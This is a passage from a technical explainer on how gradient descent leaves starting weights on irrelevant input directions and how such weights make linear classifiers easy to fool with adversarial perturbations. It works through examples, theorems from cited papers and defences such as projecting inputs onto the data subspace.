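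Some datasets combine the two cases. Ji and Telgarsky show that any dataset splits in exactly one way into a separable part and a remainder. The weights settle at finite values along the directions the remainder spans. They grow like log t along the maximum-margin direction of the separable part, which is perpendicular to those directions. For example, suppose we add a few examples with conflicting labels, in which the first input is zero and one of the hundred dead inputs is nonzero. The weight on that input settles at a finite value, while w₁ still grows without limit.

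Whether the data are separable depends partly on why they are missing some directions. If there are fewer examples than weights and the examples are linearly independent, the data are separable. If the data are confined to a subspace, as with dead pixels, there may be many more examples than weights, and overlapping classes or wrong labels can make the data non-separable. *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026) proves that its data, which have Gaussian inputs, are non-separable when there are enough examples.

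### When "any initialisation" describes a real training run

A theorem that holds for any initialisation describes the end of a real training run only if the data are separable and the trained part of the weights has grown much larger than the untrained part. For robustness, size should be measured in the dual norm that matches the attack. The L2 and L-infinity columns of the table show how much the choice of norm matters.

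In the running example, the training loss is close to exp(−w₁), so it is enough to determine the L-infinity distance, however training reached that loss. Stopping at a loss of 0.001 gives w₁ = 6.9 and a distance of 0.41. A distance of 0.9 requires a loss of about 10⁻³⁹, or about 10⁻¹¹⁷ if the starting weights are ±0.3 instead of ±0.1.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) studied a type of layered linear model in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*. They found that any fixed starting scale stops affecting the final direction if training continues forever, but that a large enough scale still affects the direction when training stops at a given loss. Some of this limiting behaviour appeared only at training losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and at ordinary scales and losses the models matched neither limit.

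Soudry and colleagues measured how slowly weights grow by training a convolutional neural network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the length of the last layer's weight vector only about doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights made the remaining wrong predictions more confident. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the held-out error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

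### Larger steps can speed up the growth

The times in the table are for ordinary step sizes. If no input is longer than 1, any step size below 8 lowers the logistic loss at every step, and classical theory covers only step sizes below that limit. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that, on separable data, the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin classifier at a rate of 1/log t for every constant step size, even if the loss rises and falls at first. This result requires the support vectors to span the data and satisfy a mild further condition. The theorem also assumes that the inputs span the whole space; otherwise it covers only the part of the weights in the data subspace.

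This depends on the logistic loss having a bounded gradient. Wu and colleagues give a two-example dataset where large steps under the exponential loss overshoot further each time. One weight changes sign at every step, and the loss tends to infinity.

Large steps can also reach a low loss much sooner. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) proves that the oscillation ends after finitely many steps and that the loss then falls steadily. With a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T, the final loss is of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/T. Gong and Li (2026) show in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that with η = 1/ε, for small enough ε, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε within a number of steps proportional to a power of log(1/ε). The exponent depends on the margin and the number of independent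 examples, and can be large when the margin is small.

If the inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is at least 1/√2, a single step with η ≥ 64n² brings the loss below 1/η. Gong and Li explain that with a margin that large, a step that helps one example never hurts another. Fast convergence doesn't require oscillation either. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that the loss falls exponentially under a simple schedule of increasing step sizes that avoids the unstable phase. Wu, Marion and Bartlett showed in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) that large steps also speed up training with an L2 penalty. But the benefit of large steps can disappear when training uses adversarial examples, according to Feng and Paudice in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*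 (2026).

Gong and Li start from zero weights and study the loss, so their result does not directly measure how quickly other starting weights lose their influence. In the running example, one step with η = 200 moves w₁ from 0.1 to about 95 and brings the L-infinity distance to 0.90, while the other hundred weights do not change.

Another option is to divide each step by the current loss. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites proofs that this brings a linear model to the maximum margin at a rate of 1/t. In the running example, this method adds roughly η to w₁ at every step, so with η = 1 the L-infinity distance reaches 0.9 after about 90 steps.

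On non-separable data, large steps don't reduce the starting point's influence on the final weights. The minimiser is finite, and *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) investigates which step sizes lead to it. Above a threshold set by the curvature of the loss at the minimiser, gradient descent becomes unstable. Gong and Li cite examples in which it settles into a cycle instead of converging. When it converges, the untrained component makes up the same share of the final weights whatever the step size.

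## How do weights on irrelevant directions make a linear model easy to fool?

An untrained weight has no effect while its input stays at zero, but it multiplies any value an attacker puts there. With many such inputs, tiny changes to each can together reverse the prediction. The severity depends on the norm that limits the attack. Random starting weights of ordinary size greatly reduce the L-infinity distance to the decision boundary, more so as the number of unused inputs grows, but they reduce the L2 distance much less.

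### Many tiny changes add up

The basic argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An L-infinity attack of size ε can change the output by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. With n inputs and weights of average absolute size m, that is

ε × m × n.

The limit ε on the change to each input stays the same as the number of inputs n grows, but the combined effect of the changes grows in proportion to n. With enough inputs, changes too small to notice in any one input can outweigh everything else in the sum.

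Random changes of the same size change the output far less, because their effects mostly cancel. If every weight is +m or −m and each input changes by +ε or −ε at random, the output typically moves by εm√n. For 10,000 inputs, that is a hundredth of the change a deliberate attack causes, so a model can withstand heavy random noise and still be easy to fool.

The same paper tested the argument on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model got 1.6% of unaltered images wrong. When every pixel could change by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong. The change is visible, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits easily. The experiment shows that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the model's output, but it does not isolate the effect of the unused inputs, because the trained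 weights on informative pixels also contributed.

### The two distances in the running example

The running example isolates the effect of weights on irrelevant directions. At the squared-loss solution, an L-infinity attack of size ε on the training point with label +1 lowers the output by ε through the first input and by 100 × 0.1ε = 10ε through the dead inputs. The output starts at 1, so an attack of size 1/11, or about 0.091, is enough to reach the decision boundary, compared with 1 for the minimum-norm solution.

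Nearly all of the loss comes from the dead inputs. An attacker who doesn't change the first input needs to change the others by 0.1 instead of 0.091.

The effect is smaller under an L2 limit. The weight vector has length √2, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.707. The smallest successful perturbation moves the point along the weight vector, lowering the first input from 1 to 0.5 and changing each dead input by 0.05. Changing only the first input or only the dead inputs would take a perturbation of length 1, so the untrained weights on the dead inputs reduce the required length by about 30%.

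### Why dimension matters more under L-infinity

The gap between the L1 and L2 norms of the untrained component widens as dead inputs are added. With N dead inputs and the usual starting weights of ±1/√N, its L2 norm is always 1, but its L1 norm is √N. The table compares this scaling with starting weights of ±0.1 for every N.

| Dead inputs | L-infinity distance, weights ±1/√N | L2 distance, weights ±1/√N | L-infinity distance, weights ±0.1 | L2 distance, weights ±0.1 |
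|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.707 | 0.091 | 0.707 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.707 | 0.0010 | 0.0995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.707 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |

An L-infinity limit of ε lets an attacker change every input by up to ε. Changing N inputs by ε each produces a perturbation of L2 length ε√N, so a limit of 0.25 per pixel on a 784-pixel MNIST image allows a perturbation of length 7. If ε stays fixed, the longest allowed perturbation grows as inputs are added, whereas an L2 limit gives the attacker a fixed length to divide among all the inputs.

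The square-root growth also occurs in neural networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard designs, the L1 norm of the output's gradient with respect to the input grows as the square root of the number of inputs when the weights are at their random starting values.

### A theorem: optimal accuracy, 95% of inputs open to attack

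The running example has only two distinct inputs, but Suggala and colleagues prove a similar result (Theorem 7) for classes with random variation and unlimited training data.

The argument uses the version of the two-cloud model in which the d − k irrelevant coordinates are exactly zero. The two labels are equally likely. The cloud for label y is Gaussian and centred at yw\*, with variance σ² in each of the k relevant coordinates, and w\* is nonzero only in those coordinates. Classifying by the sign of w\*·x gives the lowest possible error rate, and adding weights on the irrelevant coordinates does not change that rate.

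Training is gradient descent from random Gaussian weights whose scale is set by 1/√(d−k). The loss can be any convex function of y w·x whose minimisation also leads to the best possible classification, such as the logistic loss. The theorem says that if ‖w\*‖ is at least some constant and the L-infinity limit satisfies

ε ≥ 2‖w\*‖² / √(d−k),

then with high probability gradient descent converges to a classifier with optimal standard accuracy and an adversarial risk of at least 0.95. Adversarial risk here is the share of inputs that the model classifies as w\* does, but that an attacker can push to the other side without changing the answer given by w\*.

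As in the running example, the weights on the irrelevant coordinates keep their starting values. We write α for these weights and v for the weights on the relevant coordinates.

Now take an input with label +1. It equals w\* + z, where z is Gaussian noise on the relevant coordinates, and the model's output is

v·w\* + v·z.

Before the attack, the model is correct if v·z > −v·w\*. The attacker changes only the irrelevant coordinates, shifting each by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the output by ε‖α‖₁. The attack therefore succeeds if v·z < ε‖α‖₁ − v·w\*.

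Suggala and colleagues take ‖α‖₁ to be √(d−k). If ε = 2v·w\*/√(d−k), the attack lowers the output by 2v·w\*, twice its average value for this class. Both conditions then hold whenever v·z lies between −v·w\* and +v·w\*. Since v·z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖v‖, the probability of this is

2Φ(v·w\* / (σ‖v‖)) − 1,

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below s. The last step assumes that training brings v to w\*. With σ = 1 and ‖w\*‖ = 2, the probability is 2Φ(2) − 1 = 0.954.

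With 10,000 unused coordinates, the required attack is 2 × 4/100 = 0.08 per coordinate, while the noise in each relevant coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. With a million unused coordinates, the required attack falls to 0.008 per coordinate.

An attack of 0.08 is small only in the L-infinity norm. Its L2 length is 0.08 × 100 = 8, twice the distance of 4 between the class centres. The output at a class centre is 4. The untrained weights raise the length of the weight vector from 2 to √5, so the L2 distance from the centre to the boundary falls only from 4/2 = 2 to 4/√5 ≈ 1.79. If there is a single relevant coordinate, the L-infinity distance falls from 2 to 4/102 ≈ 0.039.

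### Where the statement and the proof differ

The theorem gives the random starting weights a "covariance" of 1/√(d−k) times the identity matrix. If that is literally the covariance, then with 10,000 unused coordinates each starting weight has variance 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1, so α has an L1 norm of about 800 and an L2 norm of about 10. The model is then easier to fool than the theorem states, and an attack of about 0.01 is enough. However, the proof uses an L1 norm of 100 and an L2 norm that stays bounded as d grows, which fits a standard deviation of 1/√(d−k), or 0.01. With that standard deviation, the L1 norm is about 80 rather than 100, because the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is about 0.8 standard deviations. An attack of 0.08 then fools the model on about 86% of inputs, and reaching 95% takes an attack of 0.1.

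The theorem also states that the trained classifier has a standard risk of zero, which is impossible because the two Gaussian clouds overlap. A formula that Suggala and colleagues prove in their appendix gives the best classifier an error rate of Φ(−‖w\*‖/σ), which is 2.3% in the numerical example. The claim makes sense if it refers to excess risk, the amount by which the error exceeds the best achievable.

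v approaches w\* in direction but not always in length. For these Gaussian classes with σ = 1, the logistic loss is smallest at v = 2w\*, which doubles the required attack size to 0.16. The squared loss is smallest at w\*/(1 + ‖w\*‖²), here w\*/5, which reduces it to 0.016. The 95% figure is the same in both cases because it depends only on the direction.

None of these corrections affects the main conclusion that a classifier with optimal accuracy can still be easy to fool. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) explain that training requires a model to use relevant information correctly but does not fully constrain how it uses irrelevant information. In their Theorem 6, Suggala and colleagues also prove a version of the result for irrelevant coordinates that do vary, in which the fragile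 classifier is slightly less accurate than the best one.

### One perturbation works against every input

A perturbation δ changes a linear model's output by w·δ whatever the input x is, so an attacker needs to work out the pattern of signs only once. In the running example, a single pattern of changes slightly larger than 0.1 on the dead inputs turns every +1 prediction into −1, and the reversed pattern does the opposite. Anyone who can query the model and see its numerical output can easily find the pattern, because changing one dead input by 1 changes the output by that input's weight. Repeating this for each of the hundred dead inputs reveals all their weights.

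An attacker who changes only irrelevant inputs leaves the true label the same. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such changes unnatural or off-manifold attacks, because they move the input out of the region where data occur. The paper uses "natural attacks" for changes that move an input towards real examples of another class, which would tend to mislead a person too. In its illustration of an unnatural attack, slight changes to the background pixels of a handwritten 5 make a neural network classify it as a 3, though a person still sees a 5.

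But the pattern does not carry over to other models. Two models trained from independent random starts have unrelated weights on the dead inputs, so a pattern that moves one model's output by 1 typically moves the other's by only about 0.1. Yet *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that the same adversarial examples often fool many models, including models trained on different data, and calls this the most intriguing fact about them. Untrained weights can explain this only if the models share a starting point.

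### A tilted boundary close to the data

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes this weakness geometrically, arguing that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data. For example, two groups of points might lie on a horizontal line in a plane, one on each side of zero. A vertical boundary through zero separates them, and each point's distance to it is its distance from zero. Rotating the boundary about zero until it is almost horizontal does not change how it classifies the points, but it now passes just above one group and just below the other, so a small vertical step takes a point across it.

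Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean and whose weight vector points from one class mean to the other. In a later essay, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), they show that if the classes are equally large, the average L2 distance from the training points to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified points, is

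½ × (distance between the class means) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The class means in the running example are 2 apart. The trained weight on the first input is 1 and the untrained component has length 1 at right angles to it, so θ is 45 degrees and the formula gives 0.707, as before. If the starting weights were ±1 instead of ±0.1, the angle would be 84 degrees and the distance 0.0995, with every training output unchanged.

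Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data has zero variance multiplies every point's distance from the boundary by the same positive factor, so no classification changes. If the variance is small but not zero, few classifications change. Tanay and Griffin work out an example with Gaussian data in which the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points.

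They reject the adding-up argument and offer this account in its place, because the ordinary output w·x is also a sum over n inputs. If new inputs resemble the old ones, the output and the attack's effect on it grow at the same rate. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many inputs, and trained linear support vector machines, which choose the boundary with a penalty on the weights' length. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling the model on 99% of test digits took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra inputs had not made the model easier to fool.

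In another test, the left half of each image was random noise and the right half was all black for one class and all white for the other. The trained weights were nearly zero on the left and nearly equal on the right. An attack on this model has to turn black into white, so it produces a real member of the other class.

These results show that neither linearity nor a large number of inputs is enough by itself to make a model easy to fool. But the objection assumes that new inputs add to the ordinary output as well as to the attack, whereas dead inputs add only to the attack. The support vector machine also has no untrained component, since its penalty removes any weight that does not help to fit the data. The running example is fragile because it combines many inputs with leftover weights on them.

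Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting, in which the boundary rotates to fit a few noisy points. The ridge penalty, which they call L2 regularisation, limits this rotation. A random start also tilts the boundary, even without noisy points, but experiments with support vector machines could not have shown this.

For neural networks, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists linearity and the position of the decision boundary among several competing explanations for adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along adversarial directions than along random ones, contrary to the linear explanation.

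### The attacker must be able to change the unused inputs

An untrained weight is harmless if nobody can alter its input. For example, a camera's software might overwrite the border pixels with black after the picture is taken, or a program might compute three percentages from raw counts, so that they always sum to 100. In the running example, a restriction like this would let the attacker change only the first input, and the distance would be 1 again.

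Limiting the range of the inputs gives only partial protection. Dead pixels sit at the bottom of the brightness scale, so an attacker can raise them but not lower them. To lower the output, the attacker can therefore use only the dead pixels with negative weights, which are about half of them. In the running example, these pixels contribute 5ε of a total change of 6ε in the output, and the L-infinity distance rises only from 0.091 to 0.167.

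### Projecting inputs onto the data subspace

A more dependable defence is to remove the part of each input that lies outside the data subspace before the model sees it. This replaces x by X⁺Xx, with X⁺X the projection matrix from the regression formula. Because that matrix is symmetric,

w·(X⁺Xx) = (X⁺Xw)·x,

so projecting the inputs has exactly the same effect as deleting the untrained component from the weights. Predictions on the training data stay the same. In the running example the projection sets the hundred dead inputs to zero, and both distances return to 1. The defence doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows about it still cannot get a change to a dead input past the projection.

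Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, used principal component analysis to keep only the directions along which the data vary most, then trained support vector machines and neural networks on the result. On MNIST, 331 of the 784 directions account for 99% of the variance. They reasoned that a weakly varying direction needs a large weight to influence the output, and that attackers exploit large weights. Against attackers who knew the defence, the perturbation needed for a successful attack grew by up to five times, while accuracy on unaltered inputs typically fell by 0.5 to 2%. They say the defence reduces successful attacks but does not eliminate them.

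Projection does not fix weaknesses inside the subspace it keeps. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, show that the usual distance formula still applies to a linear classifier, with the dual norm taken over the combined weights of the projection and the classifier. Ordinary principal components usually mix all the inputs, which can keep the L1 norm large, so they recommend components that each use only a few inputs. With neural networks, projection can be worse than no defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that a network restricted to the first 25 principal components of MNIST was less robust than almost any standard convolutional network, although the networks also differed in design.

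An exact projection also fails if the unused inputs vary even slightly. Suppose each of the hundred inputs in the running example is independently +0.01 or −0.01, and the training set is large enough for the examples to span all 101 dimensions. The projection then removes nothing, although after 100 training steps at η = 0.5 the weights on those hundred inputs would still be within about 1% of their starting values. A variance cutoff would remove these weights, but it would also remove the weight on a weakly varying input that separates the classes.

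## What happens when irrelevant directions do vary in the training data?

When an irrelevant direction varies in the training data, the loss depends on the weight along it, so long enough training moves that weight to the value that best fits the sample, regardless of where it started. The best-fitting value is rarely exactly zero. These fitted weights can make a model as easy to fool as leftover starting weights do, so starting from zero does not guarantee robustness.

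### Weak inputs can end up with large weights

He and colleagues derive the size of the fitted weight for linear regression with two inputs. The relevant input is x, and the label g(x) depends on it alone. The irrelevant input is σs, where s is random noise with mean zero and variance 1, independent of x, and σ sets its strength. If ⟨·⟩ stands for the average over the n training examples, the best-fitting weight on the irrelevant input is

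(1/σ) × (⟨gs⟩⟨x²⟩ − ⟨gx⟩⟨xs⟩) / (⟨x²⟩⟨s²⟩ − ⟨xs⟩²).

With unlimited data, ⟨gs⟩ and ⟨xs⟩ would be zero, because s has nothing to do with x or the label. In a finite sample, both are around 1/√n by chance, while the denominator stays close to a constant. The fitted weight is therefore of order 1/(σ√n). A weaker input needs a larger weight to fit a chance correlation. To keep the weight from growing as σ shrinks, the number of examples must grow like 1/σ². The paper's Theorem 2.1 gives the same bound for any number of relevant and irrelevant inputs, provided n is large enough.

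Because the labels in this derivation contain no noise, the spurious weight comes from the part of g that a linear model cannot reproduce, and the bound shrinks in proportion to that part. For example, with g(x) = x + 0.1 sin(πx), σ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the relevant weight is about 1 and the irrelevant weight is 0.0066. Label noise also produces spurious weight. If the noise has standard deviation τ, the weight it puts on the irrelevant input is typically about τ/(σ√n).

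### Training erases the start slowly, then fits the noise

By the eigenvalue formula, each step multiplies the gap between the weight and its fitted value by 0.9999 when the variance is 0.0001 and the step size is 1. Shrinking the gap to 1% of its starting size takes ln(100)/0.0001, or about 46,000 steps. With a variance of 0.000001, it takes about 4.6 million.

He and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.2 that the time grows like 1/σ² when n is much larger than 1/σ², including in layered linear networks. In simulations with two relevant inputs and one irrelevant input, they recorded when each weight came within a millionth of its final value, and the time for the irrelevant weight also grew like 1/σ². They suggest that small random batches may speed this up, because chance correlations within a batch can make the loss curve more steeply along the weak direction. For a plain linear model, though,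 the batch gradients average out to the full gradient, so the average gap closes no faster at the same step size.

Both effects appear in the running example if each of the hundred irrelevant inputs is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, there are 10,000 examples, and the labels have added noise of standard deviation 0.1. The fitted weights then have a typical size of 0.1/(0.01 × √10,000) = 0.1, the same as the random starting weights. The table gives the approximate L-infinity distance to the boundary during training with step size 1.

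| Steps | Starting weight left | Noise fitted so far | Distance, start at ±0.1 | Distance, start at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 6,900 | 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 46,000 | 1% | 99% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

When a model starts from random weights, stopping early leaves those weights in place, and full training replaces them with fitted noise of the same size. A model that starts at zero is much more robust at first but ends up just as fragile. Stopping its training early would reduce how much noise it fits, much as a ridge penalty does.

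The problem barely affects test error, because the fitted weights add only about 0.0001 to the squared error on new inputs, compared with 0.01 from label noise. More data helps, but slowly. With a million examples, the fitted weights shrink to about 0.01 and the final distance rises to 0.56.

### When the slow direction is useful

Slow training can also do harm by leaving too little weight on a direction that the model needs but that varies only weakly. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. Checking for a beak settles those cases, but having a beak varies much less than wing length.

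In the formal setting, the inputs of each class are spread evenly over a box, and the two boxes overlap except along the weakly varying directions. The model is either logistic regression or a two-layer linear network. Its weights must stay in a bounded region so that a best solution exists even though the data are separable.

The strongly varying directions limit the step size, so the weakly varying ones train slowly. By Theorem 4.2, the number of steps for the strong directions is a logarithm of the desired accuracy, and the weak directions need (σ_strong/σ_weak)² times as many, where the two σ's are standard deviations within a class.

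According to Theorem 4.3, the loss falls quickly to a threshold of about ν log 2 and slowly after that. Here ν measures how much the classes overlap along the strong directions, and the threshold is roughly the lowest loss the strong weights can reach alone. A small overlap makes the threshold low, so training can look finished while the boundary is still close to many points. If there is no overlap, the strong weights can classify everything and the slow directions do no harm.

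The ratio of variances is only a rough guide to the delay. The weight on beak presence does train, because every bird has a beak and no insect does, but the formula gives it an infinite training time because beak presence has zero variance within each class.

As a remedy, Haldar and colleagues propose second-order methods, which adjust the step in each direction to the loss's curvature in that direction. The classic one, Newton's method, takes too much computation for large networks, so they used an approximation called KFAC on top of Adam, a popular first-order optimiser. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, without adversarial examples.

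The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under L-infinity attacks kept rising over 1,000 epochs, and rose faster with KFAC. With KFAC and an attack limit of 0.3, it reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. The previously reported figure for ordinary training on MNIST was 3.5%. On CIFAR-10, training with Adam alone for 4,000 epochs reached about 60% at a limit of 8/255, compared with a previously reported 47% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Longer training did not improve accuracy under attack in networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network.

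These results would be remarkable if they held up against other attacks, but the experiments used only projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss with respect to the input. After very long training, that slope can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then fails even if another method could still cause the model to make errors.

Second-order methods also don't help when the weak direction is irrelevant. Under the squared loss, one Newton step reaches the weights that best fit the training data, including its noise. In the noisy version of the running example, the distance would fall to 0.11 after one step.

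### Many tiny weights on fully varying inputs

Training quickly erases the starting weights on inputs that vary as much as the relevant ones. The fitted weights left on these inputs may be tiny, but there can be very many of them. Theorem 6 of Suggala and colleagues shows how much harm they can do. It uses the earlier two-cloud model, but now every coordinate, relevant or not, contains noise of standard deviation 1.

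The theorem is about a classifier with the ideal weights w\* on the k relevant coordinates and weights of ±1/√(d−k) on the others. If ‖w\*‖ is at least some constant, the classifier's error rate is at most 0.02 above the best possible. But under an L-infinity attack of size 2‖w\*‖²/√(d−k), its adversarial risk is at least 0.95.

Suppose ‖w\*‖ = 3 and there are 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, each with a weight of ±0.01. For an input with label +1, the average output is 9. The irrelevant coordinates raise the output's standard deviation only from 3 to 3.16, and the error rate from 0.13% to 0.22%. An attacker who shifts each irrelevant coordinate by 0.18 against the sign of its weight lowers the output by 18, which makes the model misclassify more than 99% of inputs. Under an L2 limit, the same weights hardly matter, because they reduce the distance from a class centre to the boundary only from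 3 to 2.85.

Suggala and colleagues construct this classifier by hand and don't show that training would produce it, but ordinary least squares can produce weights of the same relative size. Suppose we fit the labels +1 and −1 in this example using 110,000 training points. The relevant weights then have a length of about 0.3. The relevant inputs leave a variance of about 0.1 in the labels unexplained, so by standard regression theory each irrelevant weight has a variance of about 0.1/(110,000 − 10,000), or one millionth. Together, the 10,000 irrelevant weights have a length of about 0.1, a third of the length of the relevant weights, as in the theorem. An attack of 0.18 still fools the model on about 95% of inputs. There are more training points than weights, so the starting point doesn't affect the solution.

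### The minimum-norm solution can store label noise

With more weights than examples, a model can fit noisy labels exactly. Sometimes it still predicts labels for new inputs almost as well as possible, which researchers call benign overfitting. In the standard setting, a few strongly varying directions carry most of the signal, and the model fits the noise using a huge number of weakly varying ones. Most of this work concerns the solution with the smallest L2 norm, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends this work to other norms.

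Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show that this kind of overfitting makes the minimum-norm solution vulnerable to adversarial attack. As the number of examples grows, the solution's error on unperturbed inputs, measured against the noise-free target, goes to zero, but its error under an L2 attack of any fixed size goes to infinity. The target function is itself robust because the true weights have finite length. The theorem requires only that the label noise not be too small.

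The proof depends on the length of the weight vector. Under an L2 attack of size α, the average squared error is at least the ordinary error plus α²‖w‖², and at most twice that sum. A long weight vector is therefore necessary and sufficient for a large error under attack.

Fitting label noise makes the weight vector longer. Let T be the total variance of all the weak directions, and call the part of an input that lies in those directions its weak part. Each training input's weak part has a squared length of about T and is almost perpendicular to those of the other inputs. To fit an error of size e in one label, the minimum-norm solution adds roughly e/T times that input's weak part to the weights, which increases their squared length by e²/T. Over n examples with noise variance τ², the increase is about nτ²/T, the same order as the lower bound that Hao and Zhang prove. A new input's weak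 part is nearly perpendicular to those of the training inputs, so these additions to the weights barely affect ordinary predictions. However, an attacker can move the input directly along them to change the prediction.

Suppose the running example has a million irrelevant inputs of ±0.001 each, so that T = 1, and the model is trained on 1,000 examples with label noise of standard deviation 0.1. The minimum-norm solution has a first weight of 0.999, and the noise stored in the weights adds only about 0.00001 to the squared error on new inputs. But it adds 1,000 × 0.01/1 = 10 to the squared length of the weights, which cuts the L2 distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.30. With 10,000 examples, the distance is only 0.10. As long as there are far more weights than examples, each new example adds to the noise stored in them.

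A second theorem by Hao and Zhang concerns the ridge penalty. If the variances and the true weights both fall off slowly from one direction to the next, and the noise is moderate, then at any penalty strength either the error under attack grows without limit or the ordinary error becomes many times larger than without a penalty. An error can be many times larger than another and still go to zero, so the theorem is weaker than the claim in their abstract that the two errors can't both be kept small.

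Hao and Zhang also note that the trade-off can disappear when a few directions carry nearly all the signal. This is the case in the worked example with 1,000 examples, where a ridge penalty with λ = 0.009 raises the L2 distance from 0.30 to 0.95. The ordinary squared error becomes about five times larger but is still only 0.0001.

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that, for moderate perturbations, linear classifiers trained on adversarial examples can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error, both with and without an attack. Hao and Zhang see this as consistent with their own result, since the 2021 result applies when the noise level is low.

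### Minimum-norm solutions can be fragile even without label noise

If the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, the minimum-norm solution is the projection of the true weights onto the data subspace. Hao and Zhang conclude that this solution is always robust, because a projection is never longer than the original vector. But a projection can move weight from relevant inputs to irrelevant ones, and the length of the weight vector does not show this.

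Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021), in *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, give an example in which the raw input is a single number x between −1 and 1. The model's output is a weighted sum of a constant and many sine and cosine waves of x. The true label is always +1, and the n training points are evenly spaced. Some of the waves complete a whole number of cycles between neighbouring training points, so they equal 1 at every training point. These waves, called aliases, are identical to the constant on the training data, and the minimum-norm solution spreads its weight over the constant and all its aliases.

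Suppose there are 99 aliases, and the norm penalises the squared weight on the constant one-eleventh as much as the squared weight on an alias. The constant then gets a weight of 0.1, and the aliases share the remaining 0.9. At the training points, the constant and the aliases add up to 1. At most other inputs the aliases mostly cancel, so the output stays close to 0.1, which is positive and therefore correct. But just beside each training point, the aliases push the output below zero. The model misclassifies only about 0.7% of inputs, yet every input lies within 1/n of a misclassified one.

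Narang and colleagues prove that for a range of penalties, the classification error goes to zero as n grows, while the error under shifts of order 1/n goes to one. If the norm favours the constant strongly enough, both errors go to zero. The attacker can change only x, not the individual waves, so the fragility does not require an attacker who can alter thousands of inputs. Simulations with randomly placed training points showed the same pattern.

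Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, find a similar effect when the attacker may change only irrelevant coordinates. In their model, each training input has one signal coordinate, equal to √γ, and d irrelevant coordinates that form a vector of length √d. The irrelevant vectors of different training inputs are perpendicular. The label is the signal coordinate divided by √γ, with no noise. Gradient descent from zero produces weights that are a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every input has an irrelevant part, so the model cannot learn the signal without also putting some weight on the irrelevant coordinates.

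For γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 5,000 training examples, their formulas give the minimum-norm solution a squared test error of 0.009, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero. An attacker who changes only the irrelevant coordinates, by a tenth of their typical length, can shift the output by 0.64 without changing the true label. The labels have a standard deviation of 1.

This is consistent with the point about projections. The fitted weights have a length of 0.095, slightly less than the ideal weights' 0.1. A perturbation of the same length along the signal coordinate would change both the ideal model's output and the true label by 2.2, so the ideal model would still be correct. More data reduces the attacker's influence much more slowly than it reduces the test error. With 20,000 examples, the test error is eleven times smaller, but the attacker can still shift the output by 0.35.

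## Do other optimisers treat irrelevant directions differently?

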